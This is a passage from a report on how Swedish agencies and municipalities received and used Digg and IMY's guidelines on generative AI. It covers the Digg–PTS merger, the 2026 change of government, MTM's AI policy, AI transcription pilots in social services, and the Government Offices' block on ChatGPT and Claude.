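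Statskontoret advised against the merger because it could not see a clear benefit in joining so many tasks that were not closely related, and it judged the risks and drawbacks to be greater than the possible gains. Statskontoret wrote that the government had to give better reasons if it wanted those gains. SKR, the association of municipalities and regions, took a more favourable view in *Organisationsförändring av Post- och telestyrelsen och Myndigheten för digital förvaltning*. It saw good chances of better coordination and a more concentrated effort on digitalisation, though it also saw challenges. SKR's support is relevant here because its members are among the main readers of the guidelines.

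The government went ahead, concluding in its budget bill for 2026 that Digg's tasks should move to PTS. On 11 December 2025 it told both agencies to prepare. Under Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning att förbereda en överföring av uppgifter* (2025), Digg has to be ready to close on 31 December 2026, with PTS taking over the next day. Digg also had to report on the costs and the effects on staff by 27 March 2026. In the matching assignment to PTS, Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Post- och telestyrelsen att förbereda ett inordnande*, the government reasons that a single agency would make better use of the expertise in both, strengthen the resilience of digital infrastructure and speed up digitalisation in the public sector. These aims are plausible, but they do not fully answer Statskontoret's main objection that many of the tasks had little to do with each other.

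The assignment to PTS was subject to parliament's approval where the merger required it, so the December decision was not quite final. Both agencies still had to plan for the merger. PTS had to include Digg's tasks in its budget request for 2027–2029, and Digg described the move on 1 January 2027 as settled in its 2026 report on AI and data. The merged agency also seems to have a new name. *Månadsrapport omvärldsbevakning maj 2026* (2026), a monthly survey by the eHealth Agency (E-hälsomyndigheten), has the heading "Digg och PTS blir Digitaliseringsmyndigheten" ("Digg and PTS become the Digitalisation Agency").

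The merged agency is the most likely body to maintain Digg's part of the guidelines, since it takes over Digg's tasks, while IMY would presumably keep the part on data protection. This arrangement is weak because the 2024 assignment does not require updates, so new management could spend the agency's money on something else. The merged agency would also have to look after the original text on Digg's website.

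Under the merger, Digg's task of promoting digital technology would pass to an AI Act authority in January 2027, and both organisations behind the guidelines would then have supervisory duties under the Act. This could make their advice more reliable, because they would know how they intend to apply the rules. It could also make a public body more hesitant to ask for help with a system that may be breaking those rules.

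### Slottner leaves the government

Sweden held its parliamentary election on 13 September 2026. Four days later the speaker formally dismissed Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and the other ministers, who stayed on as a caretaker government, as the Government Offices explain in *Statsministern leder en övergångsregering* (2026). By convention, a caretaker government avoids major new initiatives. Slottner was still on the official list of ministers on 1 December, when the Government Offices published *Information och schema för regeringsskiftet den 4 december* (2026).

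Kristersson remained prime minister after more than two months of negotiations, but with a different coalition. Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026) describes a minority government of the Moderates, the Centre Party, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals, which took office on 4 December. Slottner's party stayed in power, but he is not among the 24 ministers listed in Land's *Här är alla ministrar i nya regeringen 2026* (2026). The official list from Regeringskansliet (2026) no longer includes a minister for public administration, so nobody has directly succeeded him.

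Part of Slottner's field has gone to Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, the Centre Party leader and new minister for business. In *Nya näringsministern*, Cavling (2026) reported from the press conference that she has special responsibility for AI. Thand Ringqvist called AI the new government's most important issue, alongside cutting emissions, and said it had to influence all of the government's work. AI policy has thus moved from the Ministry of Finance to a minister whose main task is economic growth. Neither Cavling's article nor the list of ministers makes clear who will be responsible for public-sector digitalisation, including the agency that takes over from Digg.

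## How agencies and municipalities received and used the guidelines

### The first reactions

In February 2025, Arbetsgivarverket, which represents state agencies as employers, held a lunchtime webinar for its members on the guidelines, and more than 300 people from across central government signed up. Arbetsgivarverket (2025) wrote afterwards that anyone hoping for clear instructions may have been disappointed. Mats Snäll, the senior adviser at Digg who had led the project, explained that readers would learn how they could think about generative AI, not what they had to do. He described the guidelines as something to lean on when an organisation begins to discuss, develop or buy AI.

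Snäll also urged employers not to put off decisions about AI, which he expected to bring greater change than digitalisation, and to enjoy exploring it as well as setting limits. Asked how to get started, he suggested translation, work with texts and masking documents, and advised agencies to choose something they needed that did not involve sensitive information. Masking fits that advice poorly, since documents usually need it because they contain secret or private information.

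Arbetsgivarverket published an AI-generated summary of the guidelines with its account of the webinar. Its three points were to draw up an AI policy and strategy, to follow data protection rules and assess information security, and to consider ethics while preparing for the AI Act. The summary left out copyright, procurement and labour law, although its readers were employers. In June 2025 Digg reported that the first reactions to the guidelines pointed to a growing need for support in these three omitted areas.

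Digg also reported more requests for help in general, especially from small agencies and municipalities. It gave no numbers, and because it was writing to the government that funds it, it had some interest in showing demand for its services. Digg expected public bodies to ask for broader and more detailed advice as they used AI more. It also wanted a joint training effort as part of its existing task of giving legal guidance on digitalisation.

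The industry association TechSverige, whose members sell technology to the public sector, welcomed the guidelines as an important start. It argued that guidance can lower the cost of following the rules and get more organisations to start using AI. But it said generative AI might not be the kind of AI that raises the most questions. The government had limited Digg and IMY's assignment to generative AI. TechSverige also wanted public bodies to start using the guidelines, and Digg and IMY to update them when necessary.

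### How state agencies used them

In its June 2025 report to the government, Digg referred to the guidelines for the general ethical, legal and security challenges. It said it already largely took these into account when buying AI tools, but expected this to become harder as it gave more tools to more employees. Until then, its staff had mainly used AI to summarise government inquiry reports and other long documents, ask questions about code and work on their own material. Digg acknowledged that it had prioritised helping other public bodies over developing its own use of AI.

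The Swedish Agency for Accessible Media (MTM) based its AI policy on the guidelines, as Jeppsson (2026) explains in *Återrapportering av uppdrag om AI och datadrivet arbete*, the agency's response to the government's wider reporting order for 2026. MTM has about 110 employees. It produces talking books and braille for people with visual impairments or other reading difficulties, and lends them through a digital library called Legimus. Its policy covers how employees may use AI, what they should avoid, and how to handle ethical and legal questions. IMY recommends similar content for such policies. MTM has added a more practical routine for tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot.

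MTM's policy restricts automated decisions more than the guidelines do. IMY accepts that an agency may automate decisions if it meets the legal conditions, but MTM requires a human to make every administrative decision. The policy also forbids employees to enter secret information, copyrighted material and certain kinds of personal data into their AI tools. The guidelines let each public body decide what staff may enter.

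The rule on copyrighted material affects MTM more than most agencies because MTM mainly adapts other people's books. It already uses AI to help write the catalogue descriptions that let readers find books, and estimates that this saves around half the time. Using AI to convert whole books or describe their pictures could save much more, but the system would have to process the entire work. An exception in copyright law allows MTM to copy books, but the agency is still investigating whether the exception covers this use and what its licences with the AI companies let them do with the text.

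A second plan faces obstacles in data protection and administrative law. In early 2026 MTM's own staff began deciding every application for access to Legimus, so far only for university borrowers. This will become expensive when it extends to schools and public libraries, so MTM is considering using generative AI to prepare the material for the person who decides. The applications describe people's reading difficulties and their causes, so they often contain health data. Jeppsson writes that there is almost no precedent for such use, and that the legal assessments, documentation and possible consultation with IMY could take up the time that AI saves. This weakens IMY's efficiency argument, because a small agency has to count the legal work against any time saved.

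MTM wants practical help with these assessments from Digg or IMY, so that agencies do not repeat the same legal investigation. The guidelines helped MTM write a policy, but MTM could not tell from them whether it could build the systems it wanted. Snäll had warned the webinar audience not to expect that kind of answer.

Some MTM employees worry that AI repeats prejudice and disinformation from its training data, harms the climate or relies on books that companies used without permission, and some fear for their jobs. Managers discuss these concerns with staff because they think the concerns affect people's willingness to use the tools. All employees have access to ChatGPT, but how much they know about it and use it varies greatly between teams and individuals.

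Digg has surveyed state agencies every year since 2020 about their digitalisation, including their use and testing of AI. The survey does not cover municipalities or regions, so their use of AI has to be studied in other ways, such as through individual projects.

### AI transcription in Kalmar and Österåker

Social workers spend much of their time writing up conversations. Kalmar, a municipality of about 73,000 people, asked IMY's "innovation sandbox" whether it could lawfully use AI for this. In the sandbox, IMY's specialists in law, technology and security examine a project in a series of workshops and publish their conclusions. Participants get no exemption from the GDPR. IMY published its findings in *Transkribering inom socialtjänsten* in April 2026.

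Kalmar plans to use a ready-made service from an outside supplier, in five steps:

1. The social worker records the conversation.
2. A speech recognition model turns the recording into text.
3. A large language model summarises the text under headings from the national framework for child welfare cases.
4. The social worker checks the summary against the transcript and corrects it.
5. The social worker adds the relevant parts to the case.

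IMY concluded that there may be a legal basis for AI transcription in social services, even though the conversations often include sensitive data about vulnerable people. The law has to support the task but does not have to mention AI transcription, and social services have a detailed legal duty to document their cases. IMY found these rules clear and precise enough in principle, and data protection law has an exception for sensitive data in social care. Kalmar expected to spend less time on documentation, send fewer social workers to meetings and close cases sooner. IMY saw no reason to question these expectations and thought that much suggested the use could be necessary. It had not measured the gains, however, because the service was not yet in operation.

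IMY reasoned here much as it did in the guidelines, but it applied the GDPR and Swedish social services law directly, so the project is not evidence that Kalmar had used the guidelines. The project does show how much work it takes to turn general advice into an answer about one system. IMY's answer did not cover the AI Act, secrecy or public access to documents, and Kalmar has to settle further legal and technical questions before it starts.

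IMY found that the summary did not count as a decision under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, because it would contain no conclusions or recommendations and the social worker would also rely on other material. An error in it could still lead to a wrong decision about a family, so Kalmar has to make sure the text is accurate. If a child says that someone has hit them, an accurate record states that the child said so, whether or not it happened. IMY wants social workers to check the summary while they still remember the conversation. Kalmar aims to do this within 72 hours, and IMY accepted that Kalmar must keep the recording and transcript for that long. Kalmar also intends, where suitable, to read the summary aloud to the person concerned, who can then object to it. The GDPR does not require this, but it is a sensible safeguard because the person knows what they said.

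The review may become less careful over time. IMY and Kalmar expected social workers to be critical of a new service and to trust it more if it worked well. New employees may also accept too much because they have little experience writing summaries themselves. IMY therefore recommended training, enough time between meetings, a place to report errors and a gradual introduction of new functions. It also advised Kalmar to keep its ability to do the work by hand. These measures take time, and IMY wanted Kalmar to count them when judging whether the service was efficient.

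The municipality of Österåker, near Stockholm, has tried a similar service called Tandem. In an April 2026 evaluation, Österåkers kommun (2026) reported that its social services department had followed Digg's guidance on generative AI, which the municipality summarised as stressing clear governance, risk assessment, information security and human control. It said the department had also taken IMY's sandbox work into account in its data protection impact assessment, information classification and routines.

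Österåker's rules match this advice closely. They include access control, logging, training, a processor agreement and information for the people whose conversations staff record. They are stricter than IMY's general advice on human review, which concerns important steps in a process. In Österåker, the responsible employee must check everything the AI writes before using it in a record or a case.

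The participants estimated that documentation took 45–50 minutes per meeting before the pilot and 15–35 minutes with Tandem. Most thought the quality was as good as before or better, and several could pay more attention to the person in front of them. The effect on stress was neutral to slightly positive. Österåker warned that few people had answered and that the results were only indicative. The estimates also leave out the work on contracts, routines and legal assessments, since they only cover time per meeting. They are still useful because the 2023 assignment on AI in social services had found no evaluations that could show cost-effectiveness or long-term effects.

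IMY's sandbox could give more municipalities the detailed help that MTM asked for, but IMY selects projects from those that apply, and it published only seven final reports between March 2023 and April 2026. Sweden has 290 municipalities, so most will have to adapt advice that IMY gave to others.

### The block on ChatGPT and Claude

On 26 October 2026 the Government Offices (the ministries and the prime minister's office) blocked ChatGPT and Claude on employees' work computers. Swedish Radio had learned of the plan from internal information, Dagens PS reported in *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026). The block covers the web browser versions, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026).

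The block on ChatGPT and Claude was meant to make employees use approved services, including Microsoft Copilot. Mikael Wettercrantz, the digitalisation director, wrote on the intranet that using AI services without an agreement could have "consequences for our information security". Dolejš (2026) reported in *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích* that the Government Offices had also tightened Copilot's security after an internal review and had earlier restricted the Chinese model DeepSeek. They did not disclose the changes to Copilot for security reasons.

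Some employees can still use ChatGPT and Claude through a separate platform, which Dolejš identifies as Intric. Dagens PS reported that the Government Offices had developed it themselves. But IT-Branschen's *Intric Wins Procurement with the Government Offices for Suverän AI Platform* reports that Intric won a contract to supply the platform, so the Government Offices have probably adapted a product they bought. The exception suggests that they were more concerned about how employees accessed the two services than about the AI models themselves.

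The block is consistent with IMY's advice that employers should forbid publicly available tools unless they have approved them and have an agreement. Unlike a written rule, it prevents employees from using the tools by mistake on a work computer, but they can still use a private phone. Wettercrantz gave information security as the reason, and nothing in the reporting links the decision to the guidelines. Copilot needs the safeguards that IMY recommends for integrated tools, but without details of the new security measures, it is impossible to tell whether those safeguards are in place.

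The Tax Agency and the National Board of Institutional Care, which runs compulsory care for young people and people with addictions, have introduced similar blocks, and the Enforcement Authority was considering one. According to Dolejš, an internal check at the Transport Administration found that employees had entered sensitive information into ten different AI tools.

Other agencies can reasonably choose differently. Under the government's cloud policy, Finansdepartementet's *En molnpolicy för Sverige* (May 2026), public bodies must be able to choose between suppliers and tools, and each must make its own assessment. MTM gives all its employees ChatGPT but limits what they may enter, while the Government Offices have blocked their employees from the ordinary ChatGPT website. Both approaches can fit IMY's advice, provided the employer has approved the service and has a suitable agreement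 with the supplier.
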